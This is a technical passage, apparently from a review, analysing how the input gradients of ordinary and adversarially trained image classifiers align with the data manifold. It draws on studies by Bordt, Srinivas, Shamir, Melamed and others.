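A small $\rho$ means good alignment. The baseline $t=0.1$ corresponds to $\rho=0.99$, and $t=0.5$ corresponds to $\rho=0.75$. The tangent and normal parts of the gradient are equally long at $t\approx0.71$. Even the adversarially trained digit classifier of Bordt and colleagues has an average $t$ of 0.68, so more than half of its gradient's squared length is normal to the manifold.

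The squared version can also be measured without computing a gradient. If we add very small Gaussian noise $u$ with variance $\sigma^2$ to every pixel, the output changes by about $g^\top u$, and the mean square of this change is $\sigma^2\|g\|^2$. If we first remove the tangent part of the noise, the mean square is $\sigma^2\|g-Pg\|^2$. Dividing the second mean square by the first gives $\rho$. Srinivas and colleagues use this to prove that a tangent gradient is equivalent to insensitivity to normal noise when the noise is small.

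That ratio can never exceed 1, because removing the tangent part also makes the noise shorter. A fair comparison needs perturbations of equal length, which Srinivas and colleagues use in their experiments. The mean squared change in output from a tiny random perturbation of length $r$ is then $r^2t^2\|g\|^2/k$ if the perturbation is tangent and $r^2(1-t^2)\|g\|^2/(d-k)$ if it is normal. The two are equal exactly when $t=\sqrt{k/d}$, the tangent fraction of a random vector, so a classifier that reacts more to normal than to tangent perturbations has a tangent fraction below this value.

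Srinivas and colleagues found ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers in that state, whereas Bordt and colleagues found that the average gradient of ordinary classifiers was above the baseline on every dataset. Several differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement. Srinivas and colleagues measured the change in all the class probabilities together under perturbations of finite size, while Bordt and colleagues used the gradient of a single logit. The two groups also used different autoencoders.

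### Generated images and reconstructed images

Bordt and colleagues obtained a manifold in two ways. For the digits, they generated the data. They trained an autoencoder on MNIST with codes of 10 numbers, then trained a separate network to predict the original labels from the reconstructed images, with 96 per cent accuracy on the test images. To create a new dataset, they drew codes from a normal distribution, decoded them into images and labelled these with the labelling network. To reduce the number of unclear digits, they kept each sample with a probability equal to the square of that network's confidence. Every image in this dataset lies exactly on the manifold defined by the decoder, so the decoder's Jacobian gives the true tangent space at that image.

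This exactness has two drawbacks. First, all ten classes share a single connected manifold by construction. One decoder generates every digit from one continuous distribution of codes, and the labelling network's confidence among ten classes is at least 0.1, so even a shape halfway between a 2 and an 8 has at least a one per cent chance of being kept. An ideal gradient is tangent to the manifold when the classes are connected, but the classes of real digits probably aren't connected like this. Second, the generated images lie exactly on the manifold, so the training data give no information about how the classifier should behave off it.

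For photographs, Bordt and colleagues pass the original images through an autoencoder and train the classifier on the reconstructions, with the original labels. They do so because generating realistic photographs takes very long codes. The best autoencoders of the time needed $k$ close to $d$, which makes the tangent fraction useless. The Jacobian still gives the exact tangent space of the decoder's surface, but real images may occupy only a small part of that surface, so directions in which no real image varies can count as tangent.

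Srinivas and colleagues estimate tangent spaces at CIFAR-10 images with an autoencoder that compresses each image to 128 numbers. For faces, Peng and colleagues use the image generator Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, already trained on large, general image collections. A change that makes a face look less like a face, but still like a picture, may therefore be tangent to the manifold this autoencoder estimates.

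### Latent dimension and decoder quality

The tangent fraction depends on the code size $k$, which the researcher chooses. If one tangent space contains another, the gradient's projection onto the larger one is at least as long. Tangent fractions from autoencoders with different code sizes are therefore not comparable, even for the same classifier and images.

One could try to set $k$ to the true dimension of the data. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimates this dimension from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours, because the number of points within a radius $r$ grows like $r^k$ on a $k$-dimensional surface. As a check, the method was applied to pictures of dogs generated by a network with only 10 free inputs, and the estimates settled near 10. For real data, the estimates were 7 to 13 dimensions for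 MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, depending on the number of neighbours used. Bordt and colleagues' choice of $k = 10$ for digits is within the MNIST range. Their $k = 144$ for CIFAR-10 is at least five times too large by this estimate, and with $k = 26$ the baseline would be 0.09 instead of 0.22.

Estimates of intrinsic dimension are unreliable, though. In *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025), eight methods gave estimates from 8 to 85 dimensions for a set of 6,742 images of the handwritten digit 1, where the expected range was 8 to 11. For photographs of a sculpted face in which only two camera angles and the lighting varied, the estimates ranged from 3.5 to 26.

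A decoder can also have the right dimension and reproduce images well but get the tangent space wrong. *Learning Tangent Bundles and Characteristic Classes with Autoencoder Atlases* (2026) keeps two errors apart for this reason: the distance between an image and its reconstruction, and the difference between the derivative of $D(E(x))$ along the manifold and the identity. The autoencoder is exact only if both are zero. Suppose that the true manifold is the horizontal axis of the plane and that the decoder has learned

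$$D(z)=\big(z,\ 0.01\sin(100z)\big).$$

The decoder's curve is never more than 0.01 away from the axis, so its reconstructions are excellent. But its derivative at $z=0$ is $(1,1)$, which tilts the estimated tangent by 45 degrees. A gradient that follows the data perfectly then gets a tangent fraction of 0.71, the same as a gradient perpendicular to the data. Autoencoders are trained to reduce only the reconstruction error, not the error in the tangent. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) use the same singular vectors to project explanations onto the manifold in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, and note that these vectors span the tangent space exactly only if the autoencoder is ideally trained.

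*Gradient Descent on Point Clouds and Applications in Learned Operator Correction* (2026) estimates the tangent space without an autoencoder, using the leading eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the data points near a given one. This avoids the decoder's wiggles, but someone still has to choose the dimension, and the method needs at least that many close neighbours. In sparse collections of photographs, the neighbours may be too far away to show the local slope of the surface.

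### The angle between the gradient and the image

Another measure, which takes much less computation and doesn't require an estimate of the manifold, is the cosine between the gradient and the image itself, $|g^\top x|/(\|g\|\|x\|)$. Moving along $x$ makes every pixel brighter in proportion to its value, and a slightly brighter photograph is still a photograph, so this direction should be roughly tangent. The cosine with any single tangent direction is never larger than the tangent fraction. A high value is therefore evidence of a high tangent fraction, but a low value is compatible with any tangent fraction, because the gradient may follow other tangent directions. For CIFAR-10, a random vector typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{3072}\approx0.02$. The measure also depends on which pixel value counts as zero, so subtracting the average brightness from all images, a common step before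 training, changes the cosine.

### Resemblance to a diffusion model's score

Srinivas and colleagues wanted to know whether gradients look right to people, which the tangent fraction does not measure. They would have liked to compare each gradient with that of the Bayes-optimal classifier. Having no such classifier, they used the score as a substitute and took it from a diffusion model. Such a model contains a denoiser $F_\sigma$, which receives an image with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and returns its best guess at the clean one. The score is then

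$$s_\sigma(x)=\frac{F_\sigma(x)-x}{\sigma^2}.$$

Srinivas and colleagues compared the score with the gradient using LPIPS, a distance between images designed to match human judgements of similarity. According to *AEROBLADE* (2024), LPIPS passes both images through a network trained to classify ImageNet images, takes the activations of several layers, scales each channel by a learned weight, and sums the differences after averaging them over the image. Lower values mean the images are more similar. They plot one minus this value, so that higher is better.

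The method needs no estimate of the tangent space and no choice of $k$, and it works on ImageNet, where the tangent fraction is hardest to measure. Its result depends on the noise level, however. Srinivas and colleagues chose $\sigma=0.5$ for CIFAR-10 and 1.2 for ImageNet at $64\times64$ pixels because the scores looked best at those levels. They chose these values before running the comparisons, so they did not tune them to favour any classifier, but choosing the score by its appearance means that the method measures how good gradients look. For full-size ImageNet images, they computed the score on a copy reduced to $64\times64$.

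LPIPS relies on a second network, whose weights were fitted to judgements about photographs, so it may be less reliable on gradient maps. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that LPIPS can be misled by small changes designed for that purpose, and lists newer networks whose features match human judgement well. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models* (2024) found that edge effects distort LPIPS for images as small as those in CIFAR-10 unless the images are enlarged first.

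Using the score as the target is more questionable than any of these details. Srinivas and colleagues justify it by saying that the score and the ideal gradient lie on the same manifold. But near a thin manifold, the score is almost entirely normal to it, so a gradient equal to the score would have a tangent fraction near zero. Resembling a score therefore doesn't show that a gradient is tangent to the manifold. It also doesn't show that the gradient agrees with the ideal classifier's, which is a difference of class scores in which whatever the classes share cancels. For example, a class score contains the background of a photograph as well as the animal, and a gradient that reproduced both would do better on this test than one that marked only the animal.

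Another mismatch arises on CIFAR-10, where Srinivas and colleagues compare the score of all images, regardless of class, with the sum of the gradients of all ten logits. That sum includes the gradient of any term common to all the logits, which softmax cancels, so part of the sum is unrelated to the classifier's decisions. They report the same pattern when they compare the gradients of single logits with class-specific scores, which suggests that the mismatch does not drive their results.

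### What people preferred

Bordt and colleagues recruited 30 students by email and asked them to choose between two pictures, 50 times each. The students could also answer that the two were similar. Most had no experience with machine learning, and the researchers told them nothing about gradients or manifolds.

| Task | Pictures compared | Average tangent fraction | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which better highlights the object? (CIFAR-10) | Gradient; gradient multiplied by the image | 0.27; 0.43 | 36; 217; similar 47 |
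| Which is more structured? (digits) | Normal part; tangent part | 0; 1 | 0; 580; similar 20 |
| Which is more structured? (digits) | Two explanations of the same image, lower and higher tangent fraction | 0.32; 0.38 | 143; 315; similar 142 |

All three preferences were statistically significant ($p<0.01$), but some are less informative than others. The near-unanimous preference for the tangent parts is unsurprising because the tangent part of any vector looks like a digit or a piece of one. The instructions had also illustrated "structured" with a letter A beside a field of random dots. In the CIFAR-10 task, Bordt and colleagues had multiplied the maps that the students preferred by the photograph, so the students may have recognised the photograph's edges rather than the explanation.

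The last task is the fairest test, because both maps were ordinary explanations of the same image. The students preferred the map with the higher tangent fraction in 315 of 600 cases, or 69 per cent of the cases where they had a preference. The tangent fractions differed by only 0.06 on average, so a weak preference is about what one would expect if the link is real.

The students never compared an ordinary classifier's gradient with a robust one's. They judged how structured the maps were, and the version published in 2023 reports these judgments as Bordt and colleagues' evidence for "perceptually-aligned" maps. The students were asked about the object in the picture only in the CIFAR-10 task, and they were never asked whether a map showed what the classifier had used.

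## What do the gradients of ordinarily trained classifiers look like, and why are they noisy?

The logit gradients of ordinary classifiers follow the data manifold more closely than random directions do, but most of their length lies off it. Bordt and colleagues found average tangent fractions above chance on all six of their datasets, although for the chest X-rays this depends on which baseline is correct. Their classifiers' test accuracy ranged from 89 per cent on the X-rays to more than 99 per cent on small digits.

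The small digits give the clearest result because their manifold is known exactly. The average tangent fraction was 0.31, against 0.10 for a random direction. Since $0.31^2\approx0.10$, about a tenth of the gradient's squared length lies in the 10 tangent directions, and the rest is spread over 1,014 normal directions. A random tangent step therefore changes the logit about 3.3 times as much as a random normal step of the same length. The normal part of the gradient is still about three times as long as the tangent part because there are so many more normal directions.

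When Bordt and colleagues displayed the two parts separately, the normal part consisted of scattered positive and negative spots. The tangent part often made sense given the classifier's decision. For a handwritten 3, for example, it was negative where extra ink would turn the digit into an 8. So the gradient map of an ordinary digit classifier looks noisy because the normal part, which has no clear pattern, is larger than the meaningful tangent part and obscures it.

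The margin over chance is smaller for photographs. In Bordt and colleagues' user study, the fraction for CIFAR-10 gradients was 0.27, against 0.22 by chance. Enlarging the same digits to $256\times256$ pixels also lowered the fraction. They conjecture that alignment becomes harder as the manifold accounts for a smaller share of the input dimensions.

### Alignment rises early in training and then falls

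Bordt and colleagues also tracked the tangent fraction during training on the small digits. It starts at chance level because the initial weights are random, rises quickly in the first steps, then declines as the network fits the labels more closely. The finished classifier's gradients are therefore less aligned with the data manifold than they were earlier in training.

To test whether the rise depends on the labels, they trained a network on random labels for 3,000 passes through the data. They switched off dropout, which makes memorising harder by disabling random units during training. The labels contained no information about the pictures, but the network still learned some properties of the manifold. An explanation of noisy gradients should therefore account for both the early rise, which doesn't need meaningful labels, and the later fall.

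### Weights that training never changes

Training on clean data gives a network no reason to change its response to directions in which the data do not vary. Take a linear model $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ whose training pictures all lie on the $x_1$ axis, with target $y=x_1$ and initial weights $(0,1)$. For the squared error $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$, the derivatives with respect to the weights are

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_1}=(f-y)\,x_1,\qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial w_2}=(f-y)\,x_2=0,$$

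because $x_2=0$ in every picture. Gradient descent moves $w_1$ to 1 and leaves $w_2$ at 1. The final weights $(1,1)$ predict every target perfectly. The input gradient is also $(1,1)$, so half of its squared length is normal to the data, and this normal part is simply the initial weight.

Nearly the same thing happens if the data vary a little in the second direction. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are uncorrelated, with mean zero and standard deviations 1 and 0.01. With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies the error in $w_1$ by $1-0.1\cdot1=0.9$ and the error in $w_2$ by $1-0.1\cdot0.0001=0.99999$. After 1,000 steps $w_1$ is correct to many decimal places, but $w_2$ is still 0.99, although its correct value is now 0.

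Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extended the exact version of this argument to a nonlinear network. It has $m$ hidden neurons and computes

$$N(x)=\sum_{i=1}^m u_i\max(w_i^\top x,\,0).$$

The output weights $u_i$ are fixed at $+1/\sqrt m$ or $-1/\sqrt m$, and training changes only the vectors $w_i$. Their initial entries are random with variance $1/d$, a standard choice. The training images lie in a linear subspace of dimension $d-\ell$ within the $d$-dimensional input space.

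Every training step changes $w_i$ by a weighted sum of training pictures. All of these lie in the subspace, so the part of $w_i$ perpendicular to it never changes. At a picture $x_0$ in the subspace, the input gradient is the sum of $u_iw_i$ over the active neurons, those with $w_i^\top x_0\ge0$. Which neurons are active depends only on the trained parts of their weights. If $a$ neurons are active, the normal part of the gradient is therefore a sum of $a$ independent random vectors, each with variance $1/(md)$ in each of $\ell$ directions. Its squared length is about $a\ell/(md)$. Melamed and colleagues prove that, except with probability at most $e^{-\ell/16}$,

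$$\|\text{normal part of }\nabla_x N(x_0)\|\ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{a\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}.$$

With half of the neurons active and nearly all dimensions unused, the bound is about 0.5. If every pixel value is of order 1, the picture has length about $\sqrt d$, while the network's output at the training pictures nearest the boundary grows only like a power of $\log d$. A gradient component of constant size perpendicular to the subspace therefore suggests that a perturbation much shorter than the picture can flip the label. Melamed and colleagues also prove that such perturbations exist and that a single direction works for every picture in the subspace, but their proof requires far more unused dimensions than neurons.

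The theory also suggests two remedies. Smaller initial weights leave a smaller normal part, and an L2 penalty, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, gradually removes that part. With step size $\eta$ and penalty strength $\lambda$, the normal part is multiplied by $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$ after $T$ steps. Melamed and colleagues treat a factor of $1/\sqrt{2d}$ as enough. For CIFAR-10, where $d=3{,}072$ pixel values, reaching it with $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.0005$ would take about 87,000 steps.

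In tests on a three-layer network and on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions, dividing the first layer's initial weights by a larger factor made the network harder to fool with perturbations outside the 32 dimensions, but barely changed its robustness to perturbations inside them. This is good evidence that leftover initial weights cause off-manifold sensitivity when the data lie on a flat subspace.

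Real images lie close to such a subspace but not in it. According to Melamed and colleagues, 216 of the 3,072 dimensions account for 95 per cent of the variance in CIFAR-10. The remaining variance is small enough for initial weights to persist for a long time, as in the example with standard deviation 0.01. But the data manifold is curved, so a direction that is normal at one image may be tangent at another, and training on the second image then changes the gradient at the first. Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem.

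Frozen weights explain why alignment rises early in training, even with random labels. Whatever the labels are, every update is a combination of training pictures, so the tangent part of the weights grows while the normal part stays the same. Frozen weights don't explain why alignment later falls.

### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose that training itself makes the normal part large. Their main example is a flat sheet of red and blue training points in three dimensions, arranged like a chessboard. In their simulation, the decision boundary was a nearly horizontal surface close to the sheet, rather than the vertical walls one might expect between the colours. It passed just below the sheet at red points and just above it at blue ones, forming small bulges they call dimples. In their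 account, training first brings the boundary close to the manifold, usually quickly, and then slowly forms the dimples.

A short formula shows why a network might end up like this. Let the data lie on the $x_1$ axis again, and let the difference between the two logits be

$$f(x_1,x_2)=F(x_1)+G\,x_2.$$

All the data have $x_2=0$, so predictions on them depend only on $F$, and $G$ can take any value without changing them. The decision boundary is the curve $x_2=-F(x_1)/G$. Where $F=1$, the boundary is 1 away from the axis if $G=1$ and 0.1 away if $G=10$. Shamir and colleagues argue that networks develop a large $G$ because a boundary with shallow dimples is easier to fit than one that bends sharply between neighbouring points. If $F$ has slope 2 at some point, the tangent fraction there is 0.89 for $G=1$ and 0.20 for $G=10$.

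The linear model with final weights $(1,1)$ has the same form, with $F(x_1)=x_1$ and $G=1$. The two accounts therefore give the same geometry but different origins for $G$. For a flat subspace through the origin, the argument by Melamed and colleagues shows that $G$ cannot grow in their network. $G$ can grow if the subspace misses the origin. Suppose every picture has $x_2=0.5$, the target is $y=x_1+1$, and the model has an added constant $b$, initially 0. Each update changes $w_2$ by half as much as $b$, because the derivatives are $(f-y)\cdot0.5$ and $(f-y)\cdot1$. Starting from $w_2=1$, training ends at $w_2=1.2$ and $b=0.4$. The weight $w_2$ grows even though $x_2$ never varies, because $w_2x_2$ acts as part of the constant.

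If a network builds up its normal gradient while fitting labels, that would explain the later fall in alignment, but it fits the early rise less well. If the boundary first settled parallel to the manifold, the gradient should become more perpendicular at the start of training, but Bordt and colleagues found that it rapidly became more tangent. As evidence for this early settling, Shamir and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and found that the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. But this distance is roughly the difference between the logits divided by the gradient's length, so a steeper gradient in any direction, including tangent ones, would also shorten it.

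They also measured the direction of adversarial perturbations on photographs, using autoencoders to estimate the manifold. They report the ratio of a perturbation's length to the length of its component tangent to the manifold, and the inverse of the average ratio gives an approximate tangent fraction. They then repeated the attacks, allowing only tangent or only normal steps.

| Images | Tangent fraction of the attack | Tangent fraction of a random direction | Tangent-only attack, length relative to an unrestricted one | The same, if the gradient were random |
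|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.27 | 0.14 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 0.18 | 0.15 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

The normal-only attacks were 1 to 3 per cent longer than unrestricted ones. Shamir and colleagues take these results as strong support for their account, but most of the difference between tangent and normal attacks follows from the small number of tangent directions. A locally linear classifier whose gradient has tangent fraction $t$ needs a tangent-only perturbation $1/t$ times as long as the shortest one, which is 4.9 times as long for a random gradient on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 is the only dataset where the attacks leave the manifold more than random directions would, and the difference is small. Shamir and colleagues compare the ratios with the random baseline, and they suggest that the MNIST ratio falls below it because a linear classifier can handle MNIST.

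The estimated manifolds are also only approximate. The average distance between an image and its reconstruction was 7.9 for CIFAR-10 and 38.8 for ImageNet, while the unrestricted attacks needed perturbations of length only about 0.3 and 0.15. The tangent space therefore comes from a point much further from the image than the adversarial example is.

A three-dimensional picture can also mislead, because a sheet in three dimensions has only one perpendicular direction, whereas an image manifold has thousands. If the boundaries between a CIFAR-10 image's class and the nine other classes were nearly flat around the image, only nine mutually perpendicular directions would lead to a nearby boundary. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for such directions around 100 CIFAR-10 test images, requiring each new direction to be perpendicular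 to all the earlier ones. Across 50 directions, the distance to the boundary grew smoothly and slowly. So the boundary bends around an image in many more directions than a few nearly flat boundaries would allow.

Geyer, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *On The Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples*, avoided having to estimate the data manifold by projecting MNIST onto a known flat subspace. Along straight lines between images, the ordinary network's decision boundary crossed the line at a slant, not a right angle. They call this weak support for the dimpled manifold model. That seems fair, since weights left over from initialization would also tilt the boundary.

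Ordinary training uses only clean data, and its loss contains no term that would make $G$ small. By contrast, *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) finds that adversarial training of very wide two-layer networks, in the limit as the permitted perturbation shrinks to zero, selects a Bayes classifier that balances the average size of its input gradients against a measure of its complexity.

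### Patterns that people do not see

Noise in a gradient map may also be information that people cannot recognise. This is the view of Ilyas and colleagues, whose 2019 paper has the title *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. For them, a feature is any function of the image with mean zero and variance one. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, restates their definitions for labels $y=\pm1$. A feature $f$ is useful if it correlates strongly with the label. What matters under attack is its robust usefulness,

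$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big],$$

the correlation that remains after an adversary has changed each image in the worst way. A faint texture that is slightly more common in cat photographs could be useful but not robust, because a tiny perturbation can add or remove it.

In their best-known experiment, they used an ordinary network to turn each training image into an adversarial example for another class, and labelled it with that class. An image that still looked like a cat might be labelled "dog". A new network trained only on these images still classified many unmodified test images correctly, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also distinguish real cats from real dogs.

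One objection is that the perturbations might contain small amounts of the ordinary, visible features. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Ilyas and colleagues accept that this can happen when they choose the new labels at random. They point to another version of the experiment, in which all images of a class get the same wrong label. A network that relied on the visible object would then misclassify normal test images.

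Shamir and colleagues explain the same result geometrically. The attack moves all cats off the manifold in one direction and all dogs in the other. The second network's boundary first settles near these displaced images, then bends to fit the new labels, which brings it close to the first network's boundary again. It is hard to separate the two explanations with this experiment, and Shamir and colleagues consider them compatible.

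Not every adversarial perturbation carries useful patterns. Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that fool one network but not others, and the relabelling experiment failed on them. Ilyas and colleagues reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they never claimed useful patterns were the only cause of adversarial examples, and that high dimensionality and overfitting to a finite sample can also cause them.

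A pattern that looks like noise to people can lie on the data manifold. If real cat photographs differ in some faint texture, changing that texture turns one possible photograph into another. An autoencoder that blurs fine detail would leave the texture out of its tangent space, so the measurement would count a useful part of the gradient as perpendicular to the manifold. This could have lowered the tangent fractions that Shamir and colleagues measured on photographs.

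This explanation cannot account for the results of Bordt and colleagues on generated digits. Their classifier was trained only on images that lie exactly on the decoder's surface. At any one digit, the data do not vary in the directions normal to that surface, so the nine tenths of the gradient's squared length in those directions cannot describe a difference between nearby images in the data. The same applies to their reconstructed photographs, because the autoencoder had already removed whatever it could not represent.

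Some adversarial examples lie on the data manifold. Shamir and colleagues summarise a 2019 study by Stutz, Hein and Schiele as finding that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, while those on it are generalisation errors. An adversarial example on the manifold is another possible real image that the classifier gets wrong, so a large enough test set would contain images like it. Off-manifold examples never appear in a test set, so a classifier can have 99 per cent accuracy and still be highly sensitive in directions normal to the manifold.

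### Gradients that change from one image to the next

Gradient maps also look noisy because the gradient changes abruptly between nearly identical images, an effect called the shattered gradients problem. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), a paper on weather forecasting, attributes these changes to units such as the ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise.

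Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, write out the step from one gradient to the next. As long as the same units are active, a ReLU network is an affine function of its input, so its gradient is constant. Let $B$ be the product of the weight matrices below a layer, keeping only the active units, and let $C$ be the corresponding product above it. If the image changes slightly and unit $i$ of the layer switches off, the network's matrix $F$ becomes

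$$F_1=F-(C e_i)(B^\top e_i)^\top,$$

where $e_i$ is the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. For a single logit, $Ce_i$ contributes one number, the unit's effect on that logit. The vector $B^\top e_i$ has as many entries as the image and holds the unit's own input gradient. The logit's gradient therefore jumps by a multiple of this vector whenever a unit switches on or off. A change too small for a person to notice can switch many units in a deep network.

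A gradient can point partly off the manifold without fluctuating. The linear model with weights $(1,1)$ has the same gradient everywhere, with half of its squared length normal to the manifold, so averaging over noisy copies of the input would not change it. If averaging raises the tangent fraction, some of the normal part must vary from copy to copy. Bordt and colleagues found that SmoothGrad, which averages gradients in this way, raised the fraction on the enlarged digits but not on the small ones. It gave the highest fractions of the methods they tried on handwritten letters, X-rays and retinal photographs. This suggests that leftover weights explain more of the noise in small problems and that shattering adds to it in high-dimensional ones.

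A classifier is sensitive to fewer input directions than its noisy gradient map suggests. For a network with $L$ layers, Johnson and Rim compute $L-1$ input directions at each image from the weights and the pattern of active units, without taking an input gradient. On MNIST, removing these directions from the attack perturbations cut the success rate from 28.0 to 9.2 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 25.4 per cent.

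*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) describes a growing body of work arguing that the quality of a gradient map depends on the trained model as well as the explanation method. The evidence on ordinary networks supports this. Averaging can remove the fluctuating part of the noise, but removing a constant component normal to the data manifold requires a different network or knowledge of the manifold.

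### Recognisable structure under the noise

The gradients of ordinary classifiers do have recognisable structure. Shamir and colleagues took an ordinary attack that turned a handwritten 8 into a 2 and kept only the tangent part of the perturbation, which darkened the strokes that close the two loops of the 8. In an attack from "plane" to "ship" on CIFAR-10, the tangent part coloured the grass blue, like the sea. The tangent part of any vector looks orderly, but it would not usually resemble the attack's target class. But these small parts hardly changed the network's output. Even when Shamir and colleagues restricted the whole attack to the tangent space, the changes to ImageNet photographs were too small to see.

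*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) introduced a way to bring out the structure without the estimate of the manifold that projection requires. The method gradually changes a starting image to better match a text description, as judged by several CLIP models, which are networks that score how well an image fits a caption. Changing the pixels directly usually produces an adversarial pattern. Fort and Whitaker instead take images at every resolution from $1\times1$ to $224\times224$, enlarge them all to full size, write the change as their sum, and optimise them together.

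If each pixel of a coarse component covers a $16\times16$ block of image pixels, then by the chain rule its derivative is the sum of the 256 derivatives in that block. Suppose each of these is a shared signal of 0.1 plus independent noise with standard deviation 1. In a single image pixel, the signal is a tenth of the noise. In the sum, the signal is $256\times0.1=25.6$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sqrt{256}=16$, so the signal is larger. The method still uses the network's ordinary input gradients, but gives much more weight to whatever neighbouring pixels have in common.

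Like natural photographs, the resulting images have a power spectrum that falls roughly with the inverse square of frequency. This is weak evidence about the network, because adding up patterns of many sizes puts more power at low frequencies whatever the network contributes. It matters more whether the images show the right object.

In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) generated images from the text representations of Gemma 3, a model that processes both text and images. For more than 100 concepts, such as "Jupiter", they took the model's internal representation of the word at a chosen layer and used direct ascent synthesis to turn a plain grey image into one with a similar representation. They then asked GPT-5, which had played no part in the optimisation, to name the object. With a hint about the category, GPT-5 recognised more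 than half of the animals and 70 per cent of the seasons from images made with the language model's first layer. Without hints, it recognised only animals reliably. Wybitul and colleagues caution that unconstrained pixel optimisation can find patterns that exploit one model's quirks and mean nothing to other models.

A preference for coarse patterns could make an image smooth but could not make it look like a particular animal, so the information about the animal must have come from the network's gradients. This is only indirect evidence about label classifiers, because CLIP and Gemma learned from text, which describes images in more detail than a class label does. The method also applies random shifts and noise to the image at each step, which averages out some fluctuations, and adds up hundreds of gradients, so the image could become recognisable even if the gradient at every step were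 noisy.

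## Why does training for robustness turn gradients toward the data?

Robust training limits output changes equally in every direction of pixel space, yet it alters the gradient's direction as well as its length. Tsipras and colleagues saw this in adversarially trained networks and explained it without mentioning a manifold. They reasoned that people don't notice very small pixel changes, so a network that has learned to ignore them should end up closer to human vision. This may explain why the speckle disappears from the gradient maps, but not why edges and outlines remain, since a network that reacted to nothing would also ignore small changes.

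Kaur and colleagues also found this effect in a smoothed network trained with noise but no attacks, so the cause is probably something that noise and attacks have in common. Adding attacks to the training left the quality of their synthesised images about the same. The amount of noise mattered more. With a standard deviation of 0.25, on pixel values between 0 and 1, the procedure scattered features of the target class across the image, while with 1.0 it tended to produce a single coherent object.

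### How far the gradient turns

Bordt and colleagues trained the same network twice on small generated digits, for which the tangent space is known exactly. One run used clean images, and the other used images with perturbations of length 1, 4 or 8 found by a 100-step attack. The average tangent fraction of the logit gradient was 0.31 after ordinary training and 0.68 after adversarial training. The best explanation method they tried on these digits, multiplying the ordinary gradient by the image, reached 0.40.

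At a tangent fraction of 0.68, $0.68^2\approx0.46$ of the gradient's squared length lies in the tangent space and 54 per cent still lies off the manifold. The first part is spread over 10 tangent directions and the second over 1,014 normal directions, so a random tangent step now changes the logit about 9.3 times as much as a random normal step of the same length, compared with 3.3 times for the ordinary network. If the tangent part kept its length, the normal part shrank to a little over a third of its length in the ordinary network.

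Bordt and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on four of their datasets. Adversarial training raised the tangent fraction on all four, though they show the gains only as plots except on the small digits. It also avoided the late decline in alignment that they saw during ordinary training.

### Insensitivity and tangency are the same number

Srinivas and colleagues explain the change through off-manifold robustness, and their account starts from a theorem. Let $f$ be one output of the network, $g$ its input gradient at an image $x$, and $P$ the projection onto the tangent space. Draw Gaussian noise $u$ with variance $\sigma^2$ in every pixel and let $u_{\text{off}}=(I-P)u$ be its normal part. The theorem equates two ratios:

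$$\lim_{\sigma\to0}\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}=\frac{\|g-Pg\|^2}{\|g\|^2}.$$

The right side is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold. The two sides agree because a small perturbation $u$ changes the output by about $g^\top u$. The mean square of this change is $\sigma^2\|g\|^2$ for the full noise and $\sigma^2\|g-Pg\|^2$ for the part of the noise normal to the manifold.

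The proof assumes nothing about training or labels, and the data enter only through the choice of $P$. It holds for untrained and robust networks alike, provided the gradient is not zero. On the small digits, both sides are about 0.90 after ordinary training and 0.54 after adversarial training. So saying that robust networks have tangent gradients because they are robust off the manifold is close to restating the same fact. The theorem also covers only vanishing noise. With larger noise, a step perpendicular to a curved manifold can land near another part of it.

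*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* presents this theorem as a mechanism, saying that a classifier trained to be more robust off the manifold than on it has gradients that "are forced" to be nearly tangent. That is correct, but nobody trains classifiers this way. Adversarial training, noise and gradient penalties don't distinguish between tangent and normal directions, so we still need to explain why they reduce the normal part of the gradient so much more than the tangent part.

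### Labels constrain the gradient only along the data

Srinivas and colleagues answer that the penalty is only half of the training objective. With a gradient penalty, and with $\nabla^{\text{on}}$ and $\nabla^{\text{off}}$ for the tangent and normal parts of the gradient, the objective for one image is

$$L(x,y)+\lambda\|\nabla^{\text{on}}f\|^2+\lambda\|\nabla^{\text{off}}f\|^2.$$

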